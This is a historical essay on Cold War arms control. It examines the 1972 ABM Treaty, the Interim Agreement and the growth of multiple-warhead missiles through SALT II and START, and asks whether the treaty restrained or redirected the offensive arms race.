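Congress wanted an American system to match the Soviet one, and Johnson gave in. In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara spent most of a speech arguing against a heavy defence. University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* describes a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which Soviet missiles would cancel out American interceptors. McNamara then announced a light defence against China, later named Sentinel. A newspaper report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, put its cost at $5 billion.

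Many Americans objected to nuclear-armed interceptors outside their cities. President Richard Nixon paused the project in February 1969 and replaced it the next month with Safeguard, which used the same radars and interceptors mainly to protect missile silos. The Senate approved the first phase that August by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

Defending silos is less dangerous than defending cities. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 500 of a country's 1,000 warheads. If a defence saved 200 of those 500, the country could fire back 700 instead of 500, and the attacker would have less reason to strike. Silos are also easier to defend, because losing some of them matters far less than losing some cities. But the American Safeguard system depended on a few large, unprotected radars that an attacker could destroy first. The Soviet Union also had to consider that the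 United States could use the same equipment as the start of a national defence.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did not want a ban at first. Burr's documents show that he told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president facing heavier retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis. McNamara and Kissinger agreed that an American shield would weaken Soviet retaliation, but Kissinger saw this as an advantage, so Soviet planners were right to worry about it.

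The talks began in November 1969. The following April the United States offered to let each country defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money from Congress for more Safeguard sites, but the Soviet delegation showed interest and then accepted. Congress did not much want to defend Washington, and work was going ahead at missile fields in North Dakota and Montana, so the Americans began asking for sites at missile fields. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for them.

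The two sides eventually agreed that each could defend its capital and one missile field. They also agreed to sign a permanent ABM treaty together with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

### What the treaty banned

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The main reason given in its preamble is that limits on ABM systems would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). Kissinger now made the same argument to Congress, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

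The ABM Treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory or preparing a base for doing so. It allowed each country two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each, according to NTI. A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

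The limit of 100 launchers was just above the 96 that American intelligence had expected around Moscow, so the Soviet Union could keep its ring of launchers there. It could also keep the older radars already working there, under one of the supplementary statements in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972).

Much of the treaty blocked other ways to build a national missile defence. The following list draws on NTI and on the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

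| Possible way around the limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Put the defence at sea, in aircraft, in space or on vehicles | No development, testing or deployment |
| Fire more interceptors from the same launchers | No multiple or rapidly reloading launchers |
| Put several warheads on one interceptor | No development, testing or deployment |
| Build the radars first and add interceptors later | Guidance radars only near a permitted site; new early-warning radars only on the border, facing outward |
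| Improve anti-aircraft missiles until they can stop long-range missiles | No such upgrades, and no tests against long-range missiles |
| Base the defence in another country | No transfer or deployment abroad |

The rule on anti-aircraft missiles addressed a problem American intelligence already had. Besides the Moscow ring, the Soviet Union was building a system the Americans called Tallinn. In 1966 analysts could count its launchers and radars but could not agree whether it was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both. If the treaty had covered only weapons a government described as ABM systems, either country could have built a missile defence and called it an air defence.

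Under Agreed Statement D, if either country created an ABM system based on "other physical principles", such as one using lasers instead of interceptors, the two would discuss specific limits on it. They could raise a new technology at any time in a Standing Consultative Commission that met at least twice a year, whereas the naval powers had had to wait years for a conference.

Each country used its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and neither had a right to inspect sites on the ground. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide what they were doing. According to the Arms Control Association, no earlier treaty had prohibited such interference.

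The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The naval treaty had required two years' notice. The other party would get most of its warning from the time it took to build a defence. McNamara had estimated that even the lightest version of Nike-X, if Johnson ordered it in January 1967, would not begin working until July 1971 or be complete until October 1973.

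### Why the limits were practical

An effective national defence needed large radars, which cost more than the interceptors, took years to build and stood in the open. Satellites could therefore detect them long before the system worked. Interceptors were easier to make and store secretly, but they were of little use without radars to find their targets and guide them in flight. The negotiators restricted where the radars could be built and which way they could face, which limited the part of the system that was hardest to hide and slowest to replace.

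Neither side was giving up much, either. McNamara said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A defence would have had to stop more than 1,800 for fewer than 400 to get through. Some of those weapons were on bombers, but 96 launchers around one city were far too few even against the missiles alone. Each launcher probably took between 10 and 30 minutes to reload, which could be too slow to help during a single attack.

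American scientists had similar doubts about Safeguard. Its computers would have 10 to 20 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and guide the interceptors, possibly after nuclear explosions had disrupted the radars. Programmers had to anticipate the attack, and nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions. The treaty fits Lamberth and Scharre's finding that states are more willing to limit weapons they don't value highly, although both countries kept researching defences in case something better appeared.

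### How far the ban held

The United States activated its site at Grand Forks in October 1975 and shut it down within months because it offered too little protection for its cost. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. At the first scheduled review, the two governments declared that the treaty was working effectively and needed no amendment. Neither country built a national defence before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

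The boundaries of the ban caused more trouble. The treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles but did not define exactly which missiles counted as "strategic". Negotiators agreed on a dividing line only in 1997, and that agreement never came into force.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a national missile defence that was to include weapons in space. His administration's lawyers then argued for a looser reading of the treaty that would allow the US to develop and test space-based systems using new technology. Several of the original American negotiators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration later restored the stricter one. Burr's documents support the stricter reading because they show long negotiations over provisions to restrict lasers and other future systems.

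The clearest violation was a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found under construction in 1983. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the border and face outward, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors defending the interior.

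The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Its direction suggests it was mainly meant to warn of missiles from submarines in the Pacific. It had no interceptors with it, so it was weak evidence of a plan for national defence, but its location broke the rule whatever its purpose. The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty by installing powerful new early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. The Americans replied that they were modernising stations that had existed before 1972.

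The satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar before it could operate, but the consultative commission could not make the Soviet Union remove it. The dispute lasted six years. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

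## Multiple-warhead missiles: the offensive race that the 1972 agreements permitted

For five years, the Interim Agreement signed alongside the ABM Treaty capped the number of launchers for offensive missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines), but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun putting several warheads on one missile, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

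### How one missile hits several targets

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can send each of its warheads to a different target. A long-range missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes and then coasts through space. On a missile with MIRVs, the engines lift a small steerable stage, called the bus, which carries all the warheads. The bus points itself, adjusts its speed with small thrusters and releases the first warhead. It then changes speed or direction slightly and releases the next. Each warhead coasts for thousands of kilometres after release, so a change of 30 metres per second can move its landing point by more than 100 kilometres.

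An older method scattered two or three warheads around a single target. They were easier to stop because they flew close together. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that one American Spartan interceptor could destroy all three warheads from a Soviet missile of this type. A single interceptor could not do the same to American MIRVs.

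The United States built MIRVs mainly to get through missile defences. American planners first intended to get past the interceptors around Moscow with decoys and chaff, material that confuses radar, but they could not be sure of fooling the defenders. Extra warheads were more dependable, because the defenders would have to stop every one. McNamara made this case for MIRVs in 1966, according to the National Academies. A Poseidon submarine carried sixteen missiles with about ten warheads each, and these roughly 160 warheads outnumbered the 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty later allowed at Moscow.

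MIRVs were also cheap, because an extra warhead did not need its own silo or submarine. Several small warheads destroy a larger area than a single warhead with the same total yield. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a warhead with an eighth of the yield destroys about a quarter of the area, and eight of them destroy about twice the area.

A missile loses some total explosive power when it carries several warheads, because the bus and extra casings use some of the weight it can carry. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, list the Minuteman III with up to three 170-kiloton warheads and the first Minuteman with a single 1,000-kiloton warhead. The three smaller warheads have about half the total yield of the large one, but by the two-thirds rule they destroy only slightly less area,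 and they can hit three separate places.

### Why MIRVs reward the side that fires first

An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed or missed. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and two warheads always destroy a silo.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Warheads the attacker has left | Warheads the victim has left |
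|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 800 | 0 |

If two sides have the same number of missiles and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile uses two missiles to destroy one, and runs out before it can disarm the victim. With ten warheads per missile, each missile can destroy five silos, so the attacker can disarm the victim by firing a fifth of its force. The attacker destroys more missiles than it uses whenever each of its missiles carries more warheads than it takes to destroy a silo.

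In a crisis, each government would therefore have a reason to fire first, even if neither wanted a war. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who called a land-based MIRV a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

Not all MIRVs were equally dangerous in this way. Officials told Nixon in June 1969 that the Poseidon missile could not reliably destroy silos, because a submarine's position was not known precisely enough. A submarine at sea was also very hard to find and destroy. The arithmetic in the table therefore applies mainly to accurate missiles in silos.

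### The attempt to ban MIRVs

A ban on MIRVs had the best chance before either side finished testing them, because American satellites and radars could probably detect flight tests. Once a country had a working MIRV, satellites could still count its silos but not the warheads on each missile, so a ban on deployment would need inspectors.

President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965. Two years later, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new weapons that would have covered MIRVs, and the Joint Chiefs insisted on inspections in the Soviet Union. Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seem to have been willing to support a ban. But the United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968, and days later the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped arms talks before they began. Kieninger adds that McNamara opposed the MIRV programme. This is hard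 to reconcile with McNamara's recommendation of MIRVs as the answer to the Moscow defences, unless he wanted them only if negotiations failed.

By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests with Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more within a year. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing their launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-9. Four hundred of these missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for every Minuteman silo.

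Wheeler and David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, opposed a ban at the June meeting, mainly because the armed forces wanted to hit more targets. That purpose, unlike getting through missile defences, would remain even if Soviet defences were limited. Nixon called Smith's proposal a "gimmick". Smith said that in ten years' time both countries would be worse off with MIRVs.

Smith gave his best-known warning to a smaller group the next month. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* show that he was speaking on 17 July to a committee of officials chaired by Kissinger, with Nixon absent, although Kieninger's text dates the warning to June and his footnote places it at a National Security Council meeting on 17 July. Kissinger asked why anyone should prefer a comprehensive agreement to a limited one. Smith replied that if you leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert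 the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself into thinking you have achieved something. He also thought a broad ban would reveal cheating sooner, because any new missile would be a warning sign.

At the end of the meeting, Kissinger summarised the argument fairly as the case for a comprehensive agreement and contrasted it with the other side's doubts about verification. The American government therefore foresaw the diversion nearly three years before it signed the Interim Agreement.

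The doubts about verification had some basis. The CIA's representative said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on MIRV deployment by its own means. Inspections would also have to be mutual, and Smith asked how much secret weapons design the Americans would have to show Soviet inspectors. John McCloy, an adviser on arms control, recalled an earlier study that found the United States reluctant to accept at home the inspections it was demanding abroad.

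Neither delegation raised MIRVs at the exploratory talks in late 1969. In April 1970 each side finally made an offer.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each offer suited the country that made it. The American terms would have let the United States, which had nearly finished testing, stockpile a proven weapon while the Soviet Union could never test its own. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and nobody could have checked the ban on production without inspectors.

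Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in the negotiations, and the evidence for this is strong. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new strategic deployments, and the White House knew that the Soviet Union would refuse inspections. Nixon had also told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

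It is much less certain that a better offer would have succeeded. In July 1969 Smith heard reports that Soviet officials thought a ban on MIRV tests could come quickly, but he dismissed the reports as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". After the Americans completed their tests in the summer of 1970, a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States. The first American missiles with MIRVs went on alert in North Dakota that August.

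McCloy kept trying, warning Nixon in May 1971 that ceilings on the number of missiles alone would allow a new competition in MIRVs. The 1972 Interim Agreement set only such ceilings.

### What the Interim Agreement froze

The agreement stopped both countries from starting new silos and limited their submarine missiles. Kieninger gives these limits on launchers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
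|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,347 |

The Soviet land figure was an American estimate, because the agreement banned new silos without stating how many already existed. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put it at 1,618 in March 1973 testimony that appears in NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973). Either country could also replace old launchers with new submarine missiles, up to a total of 710 on submarines for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

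The two sides disagreed even about the number of submarines. The Americans counted about 42 modern Soviet missile submarines in service or under construction. The Soviet Union claimed 48 because it included submarines whose sections were already being made at other yards. At sixteen missiles per submarine, the difference came to nearly 100 launchers.

Moorer explained that the agreement put no significant limits on the quality of the missiles, apart from the size of silos. Each country could therefore replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried several, provided the new missile fitted in a silo of roughly the same size. The agreement did not cover bombers or cruise missiles.

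The Soviet Union's higher limits partly reflected what each side was building. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. The freeze stopped that growth without blocking any missiles the United States planned to build. The United States also had far more bombers.

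These points were hard to explain to the public. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, predicted that all but the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans would ask why their country had no missile programme if it needed one. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, therefore stressed warheads when he wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, in June 1972. He said the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

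Haig was right that the Americans were well ahead, but his figures look too high for 1972. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, count 4,028 warheads on American missiles at the end of that year. The Pentagon's total for mid-1972 was 5,700, but it included the weapons on bombers. Haig may have included them too, or counted MIRVs that the United States had not yet installed.

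Kissinger went further when he briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that month, presenting the diversion Smith had warned about as a benefit. He said the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. He was confident that the American lead in warheads would last the agreement's five years, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

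Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the agreements, expected the reverse. In a statement published by the State Department, he warned of "an accelerated technological arms race". Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones, and Jackson put the Soviet advantage in total payload at four to one. Packard had put it at two to one in 1969. A larger missile can carry more warheads, so the Soviet Union had more to gain from MIRVs once it learned to make them.

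### Warheads after 1972

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. The counts by Norris and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, cover the United States and the Soviet Union on the same basis up to 1987.

| End of year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | All US strategic warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads | All Soviet strategic warheads |
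|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 4,960 | 1,678 | 1,648 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 7,601 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 2,573 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 10,608 | 2,388 | 6,912 | 7,480 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 13,002 | 2,380 | 9,582 | 10,442 |

The totals for all strategic warheads include weapons on bombers. By 1990 the two countries had about 23,300 strategic warheads between them, almost the same as in 1987. The Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones because they are based on the assumption that each missile with MIRVs carried as many warheads as it could.

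Between 1972 and 1980, the number of American missile launchers fell by 4 per cent, while the number of warheads on them rose by 75 per cent. Soviet launchers increased by 16 per cent, and their warheads more than tripled. A count of launchers alone, as used in the agreement, leaves out nearly all of this growth. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says that the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after the agreement, but by the counts of Norris and colleagues, that increase took until about 1986.

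Kissinger's forecast was correct as he had worded it. At the end of 1977, when the five years were over, the United States had about 10,600 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,200. The United States kept its lead in total strategic warheads for at least another ten years.

But the United States lost its lead in the warheads best suited to destroying silos. The Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles by the end of 1977, and by 1980 it had 5,002 to the Americans' 2,144. Norris and Cochran list 308 SS-18s, the largest new Soviet missiles, at full deployment, each with up to ten warheads. Together they could carry 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each American silo. Smith's agency had forecast 3,200, which was almost right because it overestimated the number of missiles and underestimated the warheads on each.

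Kissinger had changed his mind before any of these missiles entered service. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that, without limits on Soviet MIRVs, the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". He said that even equal numbers would not help, because they would create "a first strike world again".

Kissinger had little left to trade. In May 1973 he proposed a freeze on tests of land-based MIRVs, which would have let the United States keep those it had and prevented the Soviet Union from getting any. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. In March 1974 he offered the Soviet Union a higher limit on total launchers in return for a lower one on MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVs. The United States could have offered in 1969 to give up a weapon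 that only it was about to have, but by 1974 it was asking the Soviet Union to stop a programme that the Americans had already completed.

### How exposed the silos were

The growth of the Soviet force led to a long argument in the United States about a "window of vulnerability", a period when a surprise attack might destroy most American land-based missiles. In 1976 a panel known as Team B reviewed the intelligence and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first. One set of intelligence projections put the number of Soviet warheads on land-based missiles as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, more than twice the actual number of about 6,400.

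In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) argues that the outcome of such an attack was highly uncertain and that the threat of American retaliation remained formidable. He doubts that the Soviet Union could have gained politically from a capability that existed only in theory.

The warhead counts support him. In 1980 silos held only a fifth of American strategic warheads. According to Norris and colleagues, the United States normally kept about 60 per cent of its missile submarines and 30 per cent of its bombers on alert. If an attack had destroyed every silo and every submarine and bomber not on alert, roughly 4,000 warheads would have survived, ten times the 400 that McNamara had considered enough to devastate the Soviet Union.

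The Soviet Union was more exposed. Two-thirds of its warheads were in silos, it kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, and its bombers were not on alert. If it lost its silos and everything in port, it might have had only 300 or 400 warheads left. The United States did not have enough accurate land-based warheads in 1980 to attack all 1,398 Soviet silos with two each, but Soviet planners had to allow for American improvements. They kept more than 80 per cent of their land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes, which made the missiles harder to destroy on the ground but left less time to discover that a warning was false.

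The table of 100 missiles therefore exaggerates what a real attack would have gained, because both countries also had weapons outside silos. It is a better guide to what worried planners. MIRVs made land-based missiles more attractive as targets and more useful for attack, and the Soviet Union put most of its new warheads on land-based missiles.

### Vladivostok and SALT II

When the Senate approved the Interim Agreement, it asked that future agreements give both countries roughly equal limits. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs.

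This first agreed ceiling on MIRVs, 1,320 missiles, was high. The United States planned to have 1,046 missiles with MIRVs (550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons), so it could add 274 more. The Soviet Union had hardly begun deploying MIRVs. At ten warheads per missile, 1,320 missiles could carry 13,200 warheads. Like the carrier limits of 1922, the ceiling left room for years of growth.

Ford and Brezhnev did not settle how to treat two other weapons. One was the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that the Soviet Union said was not meant for attacks on the United States. The other was the American long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. Ford and Kissinger did not want each cruise missile to count as a launcher. The dispute helped delay a treaty until after Ford left office.

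President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It kept the limit of 1,320 but also counted bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles toward it. Within that limit, each country could have up to 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, including up to 820 on land. The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

Satellites still could not show what was inside a missile, so the negotiators used a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as having them. This avoided the need for inspectors, but it counted some missiles as more heavily armed than they were. The American officials who said in 1969 that nobody could verify a limit on MIRVs without inspections were right about a complete ban, but a numerical limit proved easier to check because the two sides could agree on which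 launchers to count.

Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits for several years. The Soviet Union eventually had 818 missiles, just under the limit of 820: 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s. The limit may have stopped it from building more, but it had also become a target, as the limits on cruisers had in the 1920s.

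### Cruise missiles and START

The Interim Agreement had placed no limits on cruise missiles, and SALT II counted bombers rather than the missiles they carried, so there was again an incentive to put more weapons on each launcher. Between 1980 and 1987 the number of American strategic bombers fell from 376 to 361, while the number of weapons assigned to them rose from 3,568 to 5,070. Norris and Cochran attribute much of this increase to 1,600 air-launched cruise missiles on B-52s.

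This shift was probably less dangerous than the one into land-based MIRVs. A cruise missile on a bomber takes hours to reach its target, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack on silos. But cruise missiles were harder to limit because they are small, need no silo and can also be launched from ships, submarines or trucks. A conventionally armed cruise missile may also look the same as a nuclear one.

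The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, finally put a direct limit on the total number of warheads. President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in July 1991. Each country could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers with up to 6,000 warheads, no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union also agreed to halve its force of SS-18s, the missiles that most threatened American silos. Inspectors could visit missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried, which the Soviet Union had refused to allow in 1970.

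Even this treaty undercounted some weapons. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The two countries could therefore keep about 16,000 warheads between them under limits that appeared to allow 12,000. That was a little under a third fewer than they had in 1990. The treaty did not cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and each government made only a separate political promise to limit them.

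In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed the START II treaty, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines, where they gave less reason to strike first. The treaty never came into force.

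## Whether the ABM Treaty restrained or redirected the offensive race

Between 1972 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to their ban on national missile defences but more than doubled their combined strategic warheads. The treaty's supporters believe the total would have been much higher without it. Critics in the 1980s took the growth as proof that the treaty had failed. According to a more recent account, American officials meant to shift the race into weapons the United States was better at making, and never to stop it.

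### The build-up that did not happen

The argument that the treaty restrained the offensive race depends on what each government expected the other to build. When the treaty was signed, American intelligence reportedly expected the Soviet Union to have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, said in 1985 that the American government had once considered expanding to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to get through Soviet defenses. In 1980 the United States had about 10,600.

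These forecasts may well have been too high. Safeguard had barely survived in the Senate, and by 1970 the Soviet Union was already cutting back its plans for Moscow. But the Soviet Union deployed more than 9,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers that the US Air Force was confident its bombers could get past, so poor performance alone would not necessarily have stopped a Soviet missile defence.

Bombers offer a rough comparison, because no treaty limited air defences. The Soviet Union kept improving its own, and the United States responded with low-level flight, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. American missiles faced at most 100 interceptors and didn't need a similar series of countermeasures. Their typical miss distance still fell from more than a nautical mile to less than a hundred metres, according to the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*. The treaty probably saved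 both countries a great deal of spending on getting through defences, but it did nothing to discourage them from making missiles accurate enough to destroy silos.

### The critics' case

The critics could point to the preamble, which mentioned curbing the offensive race, and to a deadline set by the American delegation. In a formal statement in May 1972, the delegation warned that the United States could have grounds for leaving the treaty if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. Five years later there was no such agreement and Soviet warheads were increasing in number, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

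Richard Perle, a senior official in Reagan's Defense Department, told Congress in 1982 that the treaty had been a mistake from the start. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) also warned of diversion within defence. The Soviet Union remained free to expand its defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, and some of these defences might also work against long-range missiles. This was a reasonable worry about the treaty's scope, but weak evidence that the treaty caused the shift, because the Soviet Union had been spending heavily on air defence since the 1950s.

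The critics were right that the ban did not curb the offensive race in any ordinary sense, but this does not show that the race would have been smaller without it. They also blame the ABM Treaty for the Interim Agreement's failure to limit warheads.

### Maurer's account of competitive arms control

The historian John D. Maurer (not the naval historian John H. Maurer) thinks both sides of this dispute assume too much cooperation. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), he argues that American leaders used agreements to hold back Soviet strengths while racing ahead in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing. Limits on launchers suited this plan because the Soviet Union could not answer better American warheads by building more missiles. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, told the president privately that under the 1972 agreement the United States could keep improving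 its Minuteman missiles cheaply, with technology that "far outstrips the Soviet Union".

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents the ABM Treaty mainly as a delay. In its account, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, at first supported missile defence enthusiastically and wanted all twelve planned Safeguard sites. By the autumn of 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, so they came to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. When Congress seemed more willing to pay in 1970, they regretted offering such a treaty. The Defense Department then asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equality.

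Officials who wanted to keep the option of a future defence still got some of what they wanted. The treaty allowed research and some testing, and it had a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation and some American officials thought unnecessary. Laird promised the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue" ABM technology.

This is good evidence of intent, but it fits the Interim Agreement better than the ABM Treaty. Laird and Packard thought missile defence was an American strength, and the treaty restricted it. They accepted the restriction because Congress would not fund missile defence, which is different from planning to steer the rivalry elsewhere. Maurer himself stresses that the American government was divided. Gerard Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers wanted the ban because they thought defences made war more likely. Nixon had little interest.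 Kieninger records that a few weeks before signing, Nixon told Kissinger he "couldn't care less" about the arms talks.

The plan also worked badly for years. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs for its larger missiles, limits on launchers no longer favoured the United States. Maurer acknowledges this and finds the clearest American success in START in 1991. That treaty made the Soviet Union halve its force of heavy missiles and cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly half. The United States was already below the weight limit. But by then the Soviet Union was in deep economic and political trouble, and it might have accepted cuts under a quite different American strategy.

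### Why MIRVs outlived their first purpose

The ABM Treaty, signed in 1972, cannot have started the American MIRV programme, which began flight tests in 1968 and deployment in 1970. A Soviet missile defence had helped to justify the programme.

The American buildup after 1972 is harder to explain. At the end of that year American missiles already carried forty warheads for each interceptor the Soviet Union could place at Moscow, and the United States kept adding more, although officials had said they would reconsider. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that MIRVs could become a subject for negotiation if the Soviet Union turned out not to be defending its cities. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes an even odder exchange from March 1974. More than three years after the United States began deploying MIRVs, Schlesinger told a Senate committee that it would not deploy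 them if there were no Soviet ABM system.

Schlesinger also called MIRVs insurance in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. That explains finishing the tests and perhaps storing some warheads, but it poorly explains keeping thousands on alert, because satellites would have given years of warning of a nationwide missile defence.

Targeting explains more of the offensive buildup than missile defence does. Krepon cites Ronald Tammen's 1973 history, which traces the idea of MIRVs on Minuteman to 1962–63, when planners wanted a cheap way to cover more targets. In 1967 McNamara said that MIRVs would both exhaust Soviet defences and match warheads better to targets. After the treaty, only the need to hit more targets remained. In 1974 Schlesinger issued guidance for limited nuclear strikes, including strikes on Soviet forces, and over the decade the air force doubled the accuracy of Minuteman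 III and fitted 300 of the missiles with more powerful warheads. These changes made sense for attacking silos but were unnecessary for getting past 100 interceptors to hit a city.

The armed services' interests are a weaker explanation, at least for how the programme began. The *Lure and Pitfalls* study describes air force officers who distrusted the complicated new device, preferred large warheads or wanted the money for bombers. They also saw that MIRVs would weaken their case for more Minuteman missiles, and accepted MIRVs only when that case was hopeless. The Defense Department's civilian leaders had themselves set the limit of about 1,000 Minutemen. This limit pushed the air force towards MIRVs before any treaty existed, much as Huntington's theory would predict.

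Once the MIRV programme was under way, US bargaining over the treaty protected it. The White House resisted a complete ban on missile defences partly because a ban would have made MIRVs harder to justify. In July 1970 Packard wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviet Union kept missile defences around Moscow. A year later the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out the Americans about a total ban. Smith wanted to propose one immediately, but Nixon refused. On this evidence, the MIRV programme influenced the treaty at least as much as the reverse.

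Leaders also won support at home for arms agreements by approving new weapons. Kissinger remarked that the military had stopped complaining about the arms talks since discovering that the talks could bring "a bigger military establishment", and he named the Trident submarine missile as an example. The Joint Chiefs endorsed SALT II only a week after Carter announced that he would buy the MX, a missile with ten accurate warheads. Arms limitation can evidently add to the weapons it does not limit, even when it frees no money for them.

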